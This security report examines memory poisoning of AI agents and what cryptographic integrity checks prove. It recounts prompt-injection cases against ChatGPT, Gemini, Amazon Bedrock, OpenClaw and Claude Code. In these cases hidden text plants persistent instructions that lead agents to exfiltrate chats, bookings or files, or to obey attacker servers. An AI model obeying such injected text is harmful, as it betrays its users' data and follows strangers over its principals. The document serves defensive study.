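# What integrity checks can and cannot guarantee for persistent agent memory

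## How agents remember and what integrity can mean

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. An agent is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, connected to tools that let it search the web, open files, send email, run code or make payments. Memory lets an agent keep a user's preferences or the state of a project from one week to the next. It also gives attackers a target, because a false or hostile note can keep influencing the agent long after the session that produced it. Engineers usually use integrity checks to address tampering with stored data. These checks include digital signatures, logs that expose later edits, and records of where each entry came from. How much they help an agent depends on how notes get into its memory and on which of several meanings of "integrity" is intended.

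### The model, the tools and the notes

A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. Its output depends on its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its context window (the text it is currently given). The software around the model provides the memory. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a common design in which a user talks to the agent in sessions, each a single conversation thread. For each request, the software runs a loop in which it retrieves relevant memories, the model plans, the agent acts through a tool, and the result is saved to memory. The loop stops when the model gives a final response or reaches the platform's limit on tool calls.

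So what survives from one session to the next is usually text. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts this in a formula, which without its time subscripts reads:

y ∼ f_θ( φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

A model f with weights θ produces the output y. Its input combines the agent's current observation o and other working state s with the memories that the retrieval function ψ selects from the store M for the query q. The combining operation ⊕ can be as simple as concatenating the texts. Adding a memory changes M but not θ, so a poisoned agent has the same weights as a clean one. Removing the poisoned text from M would restore the agent's behaviour, but finding all of that text is a separate problem.

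Agent memory is closely related to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a document collection to help answer a question, and to long-context models, which take in more text at once. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory from both by its life cycle, in which the system has to decide what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. A bigger context window does none of that, since its contents are lost when the session ends. Some research systems keep memories in the model's internal state or weights instead of in an external store. Han and colleagues rate those systems the weakest for auditing and deletion, and external stores the strongest.

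*Memory tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes memory as a directory of ordinary files. The model sends a request to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result as text. For example, when asked to help with a customer service ticket, Claude first lists the directory, then opens a file of customer service guidelines and follows them in its answer. Any check on memory has to run in the developer's application or behind it, because the application, not the model, writes the files.

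### Write, store, retrieve, act

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example simple enough to test against every kind of defence. While researching a task, an agent opens a web page that says, in effect, that the customer list goes to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note of this in its own words. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups. The agent finds its note and sends the customer list to the address.

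*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases. Two of them concern deletion and sharing between agents, and the other four are enough to follow the backup note.

In the **write** step, the agent or the software around it saves something to memory. In Louck's model, an entry has five parts: the content, its origin, its scope, the time of writing, and a class that determines whether the entry may support no action, may inform an action, or may drive one. Real systems often keep less. If the backup note is saved as a bare sentence in a file, the entry no longer records that it came from the web page.

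**Store.** Memory software indexes, compresses and merges stored entries, and lets old ones decay. This stage also includes consolidation, in which the agent rewrites raw material into shorter memories. Lin and colleagues point out that a poisoned entry may gain retrieval priority and look more authoritative once the system distils it into a general lesson. The system might also merge the backup note with three legitimate notes about backup schedules, leaving no single bad entry to find.

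The software **retrieves** entries for the current request by keyword, by links in a graph, or by similarity of meaning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that differ in how freely they do this. Hermes copies a snapshot of its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks memories up only when the agent calls a search tool. In the backup case, the user's own question triggers retrieval of the attacker's entry because the attacker chose "backups" as the cue.

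**Act.** The retrieved text sits in the context window beside the user's request, and the model uses both to plan. Louck separates ordinary responses from consequential actions, such as making payments, changing settings or sending data outside the organisation. Emailing the customer list is a consequential action. The agent read the original web page weeks earlier, so a detector that examines one exchange at a time cannot examine the page and the email together.

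### Four ways into memory

Most integrity problems start when an agent writes to memory. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write long-term memory, distinguished by what triggers the write and what determines its content. They then tested attacks on each channel.

1. *Explicit instruction.* Something in the input tells the agent to remember a thing, and the agent stores it as told. A user who asks for email follow-ups is using this channel properly. But a web page can contain the same sort of sentence, and Dash and colleagues give the example of a page with a request to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. A language model receives all its input as one stream of text, with no structural line between the user's orders and a stranger's prose.

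2. *Standing policy in the system prompt.* The system prompt is the developer's set of instructions that precedes the conversation. It may tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and then any incoming material can prompt a write, with the model judging what qualifies. Anthropic's memory tool adds an instruction of this general kind automatically: Claude should look at its memory directory before anything else and record its status, progress and thoughts as it works. An attacker exploiting such a policy needs no command at all. A network manual can state that re-entering one's credentials at a certain address is standard procedure, and the agent files this away as a fact about the network.

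3. *Compaction of a long session.* When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, or ends, the software has the model summarise the history, and the summary goes into memory. The threshold sets off the write, and the summarising prompt and the model between them decide what survives. An attacker can pad a document until the session reaches the threshold, and can repeat a claim in different words so that it looks important enough to keep.

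4. *Experience turned into procedure.* Some agents look back over a finished task, judge that the steps would be useful again, and save them as a skill. Suppose a set-up file led the agent to fetch a configuration from an attacker's server, and the task succeeded. The fetch becomes a step in the skill. Dash and colleagues regard this as a higher-impact target than a stored fact because the agent follows a procedure when it loads one, and in agents that refine their own skills each run without an error counts as confirmation.

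The boundaries between channels depend on the trigger, so a user's request to turn a task into a skill counts as an explicit instruction even though it produces a procedure. Louck does not assign the backup note to a channel, but it is most naturally read as the result of a standing policy, because the agent was doing research and noted a line that looked useful.

Who writes to memory matters more for integrity checks. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read or edit the memory store, alter the system prompt, or pose as the user, and who can only leave text where the agent will come across it. In all four channels, the agent itself then writes to memory, using permissions it is supposed to have.

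### Injection, poisoning and counting successes

*Prompt injection* occurs when an AI model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. It is *indirect* when the text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool output. *Memory poisoning* means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. The backup case involves both, but either can occur alone. A hostile page may hijack an agent immediately without storing anything in its memory. A stored falsehood can also do damage even if it contains no instruction, which is the case *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines.

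Dash and colleagues stress that poisoning takes less effort than an ordinary injection, because it needs only one successful write, while an ordinary injection has to be in the context each time it is to work. The security organisation OWASP lists poisoning as ASI06 among its risks for agents, and its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* also emphasises that the system goes on trusting attacker-controlled content.

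The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended action or answer. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, defines it similarly, as the fraction of trials in which the agent takes an unauthorised, harmful or policy-violating action. Dash and colleagues instead use the term for the fraction of attempts that get the bad entry stored, and report a separate retrieval success rate computed only over those successful writes. Suppose that 100 attempts store 60 bad entries, and 30 of those later change what the agent does. The attack success rate is 30% under the first definition but 60% under that of Dash and colleagues, with a retrieval success rate of 50%. Lin and colleagues warn that published rates can't be compared directly, because each reflects its own study's protocol and denominator.

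### Four questions under one word

Suppose someone asks whether the backup note has integrity. They could be asking any of these:

- Is the entry unchanged since it was written?
- Who wrote it?
- What was it derived from?
- Is it true, and safe to act on?

Nobody has altered the entry in the intervening weeks, so it has *storage integrity*, the property that a stored entry is unchanged since an authorised writer wrote it. Its authorship is also clear, since the agent wrote it in an identifiable session. Anthropic's hosted agents come with a log that lets a developer see which agent and session a memory came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. For the backup note, the log would show the correct agent and session, which would reassure the developer.

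Derivation can connect the note to the stranger's web page only if the software recorded that link when the agent made the note. Without that record, the note looks like the agent's own thinking, an effect Louck calls laundering. The problem can also arise without an attacker. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a stored memory can preserve a weak inference as though it were a stable fact, and a reader who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell how weak the basis was.

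On the last question the note fails outright. Acting on it hands the customer list to an attacker.

Official definitions of integrity do not consistently distinguish between these. The US standards agency NIST collects definitions from its own and other government publications, and its *integrity* entry lists about two dozen. One requires only that received data has not been altered. Several add authenticity, and another includes preserving the original "quality and accuracy" of data, which is a much stronger requirement. Other standards are deliberately narrower. A note in the industrial-control standard ANSI/ISA-99, as reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, limits the term to the constancy of data values and confidence in them, excluding what the values represent and whether their source is trustworthy.

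*On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* (Sandhu, 1993), a paper from database research, orders five definitions from broadest to narrowest, and they map fairly well onto the questions about the backup note. Under the broadest, data has integrity if its quality meets its users' expectations, which include truth and fitness for use. The second is protection against *improper* modification. The third is protection against *unauthorised* modification, which is mostly about who wrote the data. The fourth is the security theorist Biba's rule that information must not flow from low-integrity sources into high-integrity objects. This rule is about derivation, so an agent breaks it by copying a stranger's web page into its trusted notes. The narrowest definition requires only that the data has not changed, or that any change is detectable.

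Sandhu insisted on "improper" rather than "unauthorised" because he saw ample evidence that most integrity problems come from authorised, well-meaning people trying to do their jobs. The same reasoning applies to agents, such as the one that saved the backup note. Lin and colleagues accordingly define memory integrity broadly, as preserving both an entry's meaning and the weight it deserves through every write and rewrite, because later decisions may depend on them. They give the example of an authorised summariser that turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

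Running the questions together leads to overclaiming. Mostafavi prescribes a signature on every stored item to "eliminate" the poisoning of RAG databases. The signature covers a hash (a short fingerprint) of the source content, the item's numerical encoding, a timestamp and the author's identity, and at retrieval the software discards anything unsigned or modified. This would catch an outsider who slipped a record into the database without the signing key. It would accept the backup note, because the note has a legitimate author and nobody has modified it. Older reference works claim less for signatures. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a digital signature as a value with which a recipient can verify the data's origin and integrity. "Origin" there means the signer, which for the backup note is the agent.

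A memory can be true without being safe to act on. Had the agent written "a web page I read says customer lists go to this address", the note would have been accurate, but obeying it would still have been a disaster. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, has one failure category for low-authority memory that the agent treats as authoritative, whether or not the content is correct, and another for rules that were right in their original setting but that the agent applies outside it. Lin and colleagues similarly hold that permission to write an entry is not enough to justify using it in an action, which also requires checking the entry's factual basis and the permission to act. Their example is a former company policy, which an auditor of past decisions needs to retrieve but which should not guide today's task.

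## Case reports of persistent injection in deployed products

The backup note was an invented example, but since 2024 researchers have produced the same effect in real products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Amazon's service for building agents. Most of them attacked their own accounts and published the results. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but there is much less evidence that anyone uses them against strangers. At least one widely quoted case is fiction that a security company wrote to illustrate the threat.

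Each case can also be used to test whether signatures would have helped. Assuming a well-built system, where an attacker can't reach the signing key, a signature helps only if something other than an authorised writer changed the store.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, began with ChatGPT soon after OpenAI added memory to it in 2024. Memory was on by default. His post *ChatGPT* examines injection through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. In May 2024 he reported that text from any of these sources could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue rather than a security concern.

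Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a full attack that was sent to OpenAI in June. A user of the ChatGPT app for macOS opens an untrusted web page or document containing instructions that lead ChatGPT to call its own memory tool and store an instruction to spy on the user. In every later conversation, ChatGPT displays an image from the attacker's server, which can be invisible, and the image's address contains whatever the user typed and ChatGPT answered. Nothing in the attack makes the memory entry expire, so the leak continues until someone finds and deletes the entry.

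OpenAI already guarded against this kind of leak by checking whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran inside each app, and the macOS and Android apps were still vulnerable when they shipped. In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the macOS app by blocking the route by which the data left. Rehberger stated explicitly that a website could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

A signature would have made no difference, because ChatGPT's memory tool is an authorised writer. In a follow-up, Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger showed compromised ChatGPT instances taking fresh instructions from a central server over time. A signature on a stored entry covers only that entry, so the attacker can change what the server sends without altering the entry. Malicious writes to memory also remained possible. In Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration, a shared file put instructions into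 ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering any question.

Google generally prevents Gemini from calling sensitive tools while it processes untrusted material, and this restriction seemed to cover its memory tool. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) bypasses the restriction by delaying the memory call until the user replies. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document make Gemini write in the summary that it should save certain facts if the user replies with some ordinary word, and then ask a question that invites that word. When the user answers with it, Gemini treats the save as the user's own request.

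Rehberger planted false personal details in Gemini's memory, where they can persist across sessions, and Gemini used them when he asked it his age. The harm was modest, and Google rated both likelihood and impact as low but left open the possibility of a later fix. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could be significant. Gemini shows a notice with a link whenever it writes to memory, so an attentive user could have noticed the false details being saved.

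The Gemini entry would also have carried a valid signature. It might have looked legitimate even in a fuller record, because the write immediately followed a message from the user. Software that recorded only which message triggered the write would have attributed it to the victim.

### Amazon's session summariser

In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, targeted a different component, the session summaries in Amazon Bedrock Agents. These agents can have a model summarise each session when it ends, and they insert the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. This is the compaction channel described earlier.

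Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. It used Amazon's default prompts and left the optional filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. The attacker persuades the victim to give the assistant a link to a page containing text invisible to human visitors. This text imitates the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's instructions, so the summarising model processes the attacker's text as part of its instructions. Nothing odd appears in the chat, because the text is unrelated to the user's request. When the session ends, the model writes its usual summary of the user's goals and the assistant's actions, adds the attacker's instructions under an invented heading, and the software stores the whole summary.

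Several days later the user came back to book a trip. The assistant booked it and silently sent the details to the attacker by requesting a web address that encoded them. Developers can set Bedrock to keep memories for up to 365 days.

Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate with Guardrails. Unit 42 accepted that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but did not report testing the attack with them switched on. Unit 42 regards prompt injection in general as unsolved. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells a filter.

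The attacker controlled only one field of the summariser's input, the text of the fetched page. The platform then worked as designed. A signature on the summary would have guaranteed only that it matched what the summariser produced, including the attacker's lines.

### Links that plant recommendations

The best evidence of real-world use concerns advertising. On 10 February Microsoft (2026) reported on a 60-day review of AI-related web addresses in email traffic. Its Defender researchers found 50 distinct prompts that tried to influence assistants' memories for promotional purposes, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, several in health or finance, and one was a security vendor.

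Most major assistants accept a web address with a prompt already filled in, so the method needs no hidden text. A company puts such an address behind a button that offers an AI summary of its article. One click opens the reader's assistant and runs a prompt that asks for the summary and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies tried to insert whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that their makers market as a way to build "presence in AI memory".

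Microsoft counted prompts but doesn't report the number of clicks or of entries that assistants stored. It found that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. Its example of a successful write used a fictional website, which an assistant saved to its memories as a trusted source. The report's account of an executive who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. There is therefore good evidence that dozens of companies attempted to inject memories, but no measured harm. If a write succeeds, the entry persists across conversations until the user removes it. Microsoft says it protects its own products with prompt filters, separation of user instructions from outside content, and settings that let users inspect their memories.

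The link puts the company's words into the user's own input box, so the assistant would sign the entry as something the user asked for. An *origin label*, a trust level that software assigns according to the channel an entry came by, would also be wrong, because the input box is the most trusted channel. To label the entry correctly, the software would have to record that a link, not the user's keyboard, had filled in the prompt. Dash and colleagues cite Microsoft's report as a real-world incident, but their threat model excludes posing as the user, so it doesn't cover the one campaign with solid numbers.

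### OpenClaw and its files

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. It runs continuously on the user's own machine, takes orders through chat apps and can execute commands. It searches its memories on request but loads some text files automatically. Two of these are SOUL.md, which defines the agent's identity and limits, and AGENTS.md, which sets its operating rules, so a line added to either file becomes a standing instruction.

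Several groups attacked OpenClaw within weeks. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, used text in a web page to install a backdoor that persisted through the agent's local memory. MITRE (2026), which runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists OpenClaw attack techniques and describes all of them as fairly mature, meaning that somebody had "either demonstrated or realized" them elsewhere, which could mean in a researcher's test or in a crime.

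Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* gives the fullest account. An employee has connected OpenClaw to the company's Slack and Google accounts and asks it to process a document. Instructions deep in the document lead the agent to add a new chat channel, a Telegram bot that the attacker has already set up. The attacker can then give the agent orders through that channel. In the demonstration, Zenity told the agent to steal and delete files, then to create a scheduled task in Windows. The task rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes to direct OpenClaw to fetch further instructions from an outside server. Zenity kept control of the agent even after restarts and the removal of the Telegram channel. Zenity reports no response from OpenClaw's developers and stresses that the attack needed no software vulnerability.

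Signatures would have caught part of this attack. The agent itself added the chat channel, which is a setting, so a check on memory entries would not have examined it. The scheduled task, however, was an outside program that altered a file. If SOUL.md had required the owner's signature, made with a key that neither the agent nor the user's account could reach, verification would have failed after the first rewrite. By then the attacker could already run commands on the computer, and Zenity went on to install a conventional remote-control program, so rejecting the altered file would have removed only one of several footholds.

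In a controlled test, Lakera researchers (February 2026) sent an agent messages on the chat platform Discord. Over many interactions, the agent's stored memories shifted until it ran a malicious file and gave the researchers remote access to the test machine. The attack needed no single hostile entry, and an integrity check would have approved each small revision because the agent made it in the ordinary way.

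### Attackers who changed memory directly

Storage integrity checks work better against attacks that bypass the agent's judgement. Researchers at Cisco found such a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code keeps notes in MEMORY.md files, and the version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these into the system prompt.

The attack starts when the user asks Claude to set up a code repository. Claude offers to install the packages the repository requires, and the user agrees. One package includes an installation script, a standard feature of the JavaScript package manager npm, and the script overwrites the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changes a settings file so that extra text reaches Claude before each prompt, and edits the user's shell configuration to turn automatic memory back on if the user has turned it off. The effect carried over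 to every project and persisted after reboots. When asked where to keep a secret access key, the poisoned agent recommended a source file that the project's other developers would receive, and gave no warning.

A script wrote those files, not a model. If the memory had been signed with a key the script could not access, a signature check would have exposed the replacement the next time Claude Code loaded it. The settings file fed text to Claude by another path, so the check would have to cover that file too. However, Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of a machine, including scripts running as the user, and intentionally allows them to modify settings and memories. On that view, the script was an authorised writer and storage integrity was never broken. A system that signed files for any program running under the user's account would have signed the poisoned notes.

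Anthropic addressed the problem in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives the files' contents less authority but does not restrict who can write to them. Cisco judged that the change significantly reduced the risk.

Unit 42 found a second example in the starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, another Amazon service for running agents. The toolkit gave each new agent permissions covering every memory store in the customer's account, so an attacker who took over one agent could read or poison the memory of all the others. The attacker needed only the identifier of the target's memory. Unit 42 recovered one from the target agent's software image, which the same permissions allowed it to download. In its test configuration, the toolkit kept memories for 30 days.

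Unit 42 reported this in November 2025. Amazon's security team replied that nobody should use the automatic permissions in a production system, and Amazon added a warning to the documentation. Unit 42 showed the download and the identifier in its write-up, and inferred the poisoning step from the permissions.

Whether signatures help here depends on who holds the keys. If each agent signs its own entries and accepts no others, an entry from a neighbouring agent fails verification. If the memory service signs whatever a permitted caller submits, the same entry passes. Amazon recommends narrower permissions, which would have prevented the problem without any cryptography.

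A signature does not always help, even when an attack bypasses the agent's judgement. In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, reported a *cross-site request forgery* against ChatGPT, in which a hostile web page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site and the browser automatically attaches the victim's login. The request put instructions into ChatGPT's memory, where they applied on every device on which the victim used the account. When the user later asked for a program, ChatGPT added lines that fetched code from the attacker's server, with at most a mild warning. LayerX notified OpenAI but described no fix, and it withheld the technical details. The request would have appeared to OpenAI's servers to come from the account's owner, so a signature applied there would have attributed the entry to that owner.

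The clearest case for storage integrity is a skill, or add-on, from OpenClaw's public marketplace. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes "devinism", which presents itself as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its instructions ask the user to run an installer, which adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Those lines may remain after the skill is deleted, and OpenClaw keeps loading them. VirusTotal recommends protecting such files like login keys, by making them unchangeable by default, monitoring them and reviewing any edit. That would have worked here unless the user approved the edit along with the installation.

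### How common is it?

Devinism was publicly available, so it is more than a laboratory demonstration. But VirusTotal reports no victims or installation count, and the skill's author disclaims any harmful purpose. *ClawdPwned* provides one of the few rates for the marketplace. It audited 2,556 OpenClaw skills and found 49 that were likely malicious, or just under 2%. Its summary highlights five of them: three take card details, logins or cryptocurrency keys, one manipulates online votes, and one poisons the agent's memory. VirusTotal also examined "wake-up", another skill from the publisher of the memory-poisoning one. It has the agent contact an outside server every four hours and keeps a tally of "infections". VirusTotal thought it looked like an art project or a social experiment.

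According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills from the same marketplace that it analysed in the first few weeks. That is far above the audit's figure, but the two counts measure different things, and neither is a rate of memory poisoning. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* uses "poisoning" in a different sense, for a campaign that filled the marketplace with bad skills, most of which downloaded malware, opened remote connections or stole data.

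Unit 42's own review, covering February to May 2026, found five malicious skills that the marketplace's scanners had not blocked. Two delivered programs that steal data, one hid a similar program behind 22 megabytes of padding, and two ran financial schemes. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 does not describe any of them as altering the agent's memory. Each time one of the financial skills ran, it fetched a list of affiliate links from its publisher's server and instructed the agent to recommend them. This achieved the result that Microsoft's advertisers wanted by simpler means, which suggests that criminals who can get a skill installed may have little need to plant a memory.

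In August 2026 the press took up a travel example constructed by Forcepoint, a security company. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake firm as the official provider for urgent bookings, and saves this as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the firm. Nobody has reported this happening to a traveller, so the example is not evidence of how often such attacks occur. It is plausible, though, and close to the attacks on ChatGPT and Bedrock, and a signature on the saved fact would be valid for the same reason as in those cases. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* called it a scenario that could "easily mimic real life", and noted that researchers have hardly studied how well such attacks work in realistic deployments. In November, O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning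 and who is at risk?*, an article prompted by Forcepoint's work, still presented memory poisoning as something researchers warn about.

Case reports don't show how often persistent injection succeeds. Researchers publish the attack that worked, usually without the number of attempts that failed, and a product may change within weeks. Rehberger's original attack text for ChatGPT stopped working in July 2024, before the official fix, and he had to find another. Some victims may also go unnoticed, because a biased recommendation looks like any other and Bedrock's travel assistant completed the booking correctly while it leaked the details. A user who does find a strange entry may be unable to report it as an attack because, as Dash and colleagues observe, current systems have no robust way to trace a stored entry to its source.

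## What signatures and tamper-evident logs prove

In the cases above, a signature check would have detected the change when the installation script overwrote Claude Code's memory files, provided the script couldn't reach the signing key. The entries that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote under an attacker's influence would have passed the same check. Both results follow from the cryptography, which compares stored bytes with a value that depends on a key or with one recorded earlier.

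### Hashes, tags and signatures

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the backup note produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who keeps the note's hash somewhere safe can later recompute it and compare the two to check whether the note has changed. Storing the hash in the same database as the note gives no such protection, because computing a hash requires no secret and an attacker who edits the note can replace its hash too.

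A *message authentication code* (MAC) adds a secret key. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, define a widely used version, which produces a tag like this:

HMAC(K, text) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text ) )

H is a hash function, K is the key, ‖ joins two strings and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The strings ipad and opad are fixed and public. H processes the key twice, first with the text and then with the result of that first hash. A program that holds K checks a tag by recomputing it.

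Forging tags by brute force is impractical. Even with the older hash function MD5, the best attack known to Krawczyk and colleagues required correct tags for about 2^64 texts, or 250,000 years of traffic at one gigabit per second. They also noted that breaking a MAC would not affect messages authenticated in the past. This does not hold for agent memory, because the software checks old entries again at every read, so an operator would have to re-tag the whole store after a break.

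A matching tag proves to a key holder that someone with the key tagged exactly these bytes. It can't prove this to an outsider, because anyone able to check the tag could also have made it.

A *digital signature* uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The public key cannot be used to make signatures, so a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*). All of this assumes that the public key belongs to the signer and that nobody else has the private key.

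### Chains and Merkle logs

Tags and signatures protect entries one at a time. A *hash chain* also protects their order, because each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H( h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i )

Changing, removing or inserting an entry alters every later hash. Anyone with a trusted copy of the latest hash can check the complete history, but has to process all of it.

A *Merkle log* makes the check much cheaper. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, describe one for the certificates that identify websites to browsers. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value is left, the *root*. With seven entries the tree looks like this, where H12 is the combined hash of entries 1 and 2:

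```
                 root
               /      \
          H1-4          H5-7
         /    \        /    \
      H12     H34    H56     H7
      / \     / \    / \
    H1   H2 H3   H4 H5  H6
```

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 4, the log supplies H3, H12 and H5-7. The verifier hashes entry 4, combines the result with H3 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1-4, and combines that with H5-7 to get the root. If the computed root matches one the verifier already trusts, the entry is in the log. A proof needs at most three supplied hashes for a log of seven entries, and at most 20 for a log of a million.

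A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the verifier recorded the root, H1-4, when the log had four entries. The log now supplies H5-7. If H1-4 and H5-7 combine to give the current root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

Both proofs work for anyone who holds a reliable copy of the root, including people outside the organisation that runs the log. But an operator could show different trees to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore have each log sign its roots, and they expect auditors to compare the roots they have received. Two conflicting signed roots prove misbehaviour. If nobody outside the organisation has a copy of the root, the operator can rebuild the entire tree without causing any proof to fail. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, replaced the 2013 protocol in 2021, though agent-memory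 designers still borrow from the original.

### The backup note in two designs

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, protects each memory with a tag:

tag = HMAC_K( content ‖ session ID ‖ timestamp )

When the agent saves the backup note, the software passes it to a signing service, which uses the key K to compute a tag for the note. At retrieval, the software recomputes the tags and considers only the entries that match. If an attacker gets into the database and changes the email address in the note, the old tag will no longer match.

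To insert a new note without K, an attacker must produce a valid 256-bit tag. Sharma bounds the chance of this at 2^−256, or about 1 in 10^77. That bound is for a single guess and assumes that HMAC's output looks random to anyone without K. The chance remains negligible over any feasible number of guesses.

The bound covers only writers without access to the signing service. The agent has access, so the original backup note gets a valid tag. Sharma acknowledges that tags give no protection in this situation, and SMSR has a second component for it. This component answers each question several times, using random samples of the memories, and takes a vote.

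An implementation of the formula has to mark where each of the three fields ends. If it ran them together, an attacker could move characters from the end of the content to the start of the session ID without changing the tag.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, deal with this by converting every record to a canonical encoding, so that it has only one possible sequence of bytes. Their system, MemLineage, also gives each registered writer a separate key, whether the writer is the user, an agent or a tool. A record contains:

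- an entry ID, the content, the writer, the time and a random number;
- a hash of the source material and a hash of the prompt at the time of writing;
- a trust level, and a list of the earlier entries that the new one draws on, which feeds a derivation graph.

The writer signs all of these fields with Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme. The software then adds SHA-256(entry ID ‖ signature) as a leaf in a Merkle log modelled on Certificate Transparency. On each read, the software verifies the signature and checks an inclusion proof against the latest root, and drops any entry that fails either check.

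Editing the address in the backup note breaks the signature. An attacker who signs a replacement with a new key also fails, because the software accepts only public keys from a registry on the host. The agent's original note passes both checks, since the agent signed it with a registered key and the software logged it. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that a signature shows who signed an entry, not what it was derived from. Nobody could recover the web page from the hash of the source material alone, but if an investigator had kept a copy of the page, a match would confirm which version the software had recorded as the source.

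### Why a hostile note can verify

Checking a signature or authentication tag cannot establish why an agent saved a note. The verification procedure takes a key, some bytes and a tag or signature, and returns yes or no. Suppose an agent saves the sentence "customer lists go to this address" in two sessions, once because the user asked it to and once because it read the sentence on a stranger's web page. If the agent signs identical bytes with the same key, the procedure has to accept both notes or reject both. A longer key or a better algorithm doesn't change this, because the agent's reason for saving the note is still not one of the procedure's inputs.

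Adding a source field to the signed bytes lets the signature prove which source the signer recorded. Whether that record is correct depends on the software that filled in the field.

Software publishers have had the same problem. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network-management product. The attackers inserted a backdoor into an update before SolarWinds signed it, so the signature was genuine and customers' computers correctly verified it. Thousands of customers installed the update.

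Similarly, a certificate authority can be tricked into signing a website certificate for the wrong party, and the signature will still be valid. Certificate Transparency was created to address this problem, but Laurie and colleagues note that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". The logs help only if domain owners watch them for certificates they never requested and have those certificates revoked.

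This approach is harder to apply to agent memory. A domain owner knows which certificates are legitimate, but a user reading several hundred notes in an agent's own wording may not recognise the one that came from a stranger's web page. The agent may also act on that note before anyone checks it.

### Attacks that need no forgery

Signing each entry does not detect all tampering, even of the plain kind. An attacker who can change the store but lacks the signing key can still delete entries, restore old ones or copy genuine ones.

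**Deletion.** If an attacker removes a signed rule against emailing customer lists from the memory, every remaining entry still verifies. The attacker in Sharma's threat model can insert entries but cannot edit or delete them, so SMSR offers no guarantee here. In MemLineage, a legitimate deletion adds a *tombstone* to the log that names the deleted entry and gives the reason, and the original leaf stays in place. A leaf with neither a stored entry nor a tombstone is therefore evidence of tampering. Someone has to look for such leaves, because the checks at read time examine only the entries that the software retrieves, and a missing entry is never retrieved. The leaf is only a hash, so an auditor can tell that an entry is gone but can't restore its text.

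**Rollback** means replacing the store with an older copy. Suppose the user deleted the backup note last week, and the attacker restores a copy from the week before. The note comes back with its valid tag or signature. In MemLineage it also has a valid inclusion proof against the latest root, because leaves stay in the log after deletion. The proof shows only that somebody once logged the note, not that it is still in force. To catch the restored note, the software would also have to look for a tombstone, and the read procedure Ouyang and Hou describe does not include that step.

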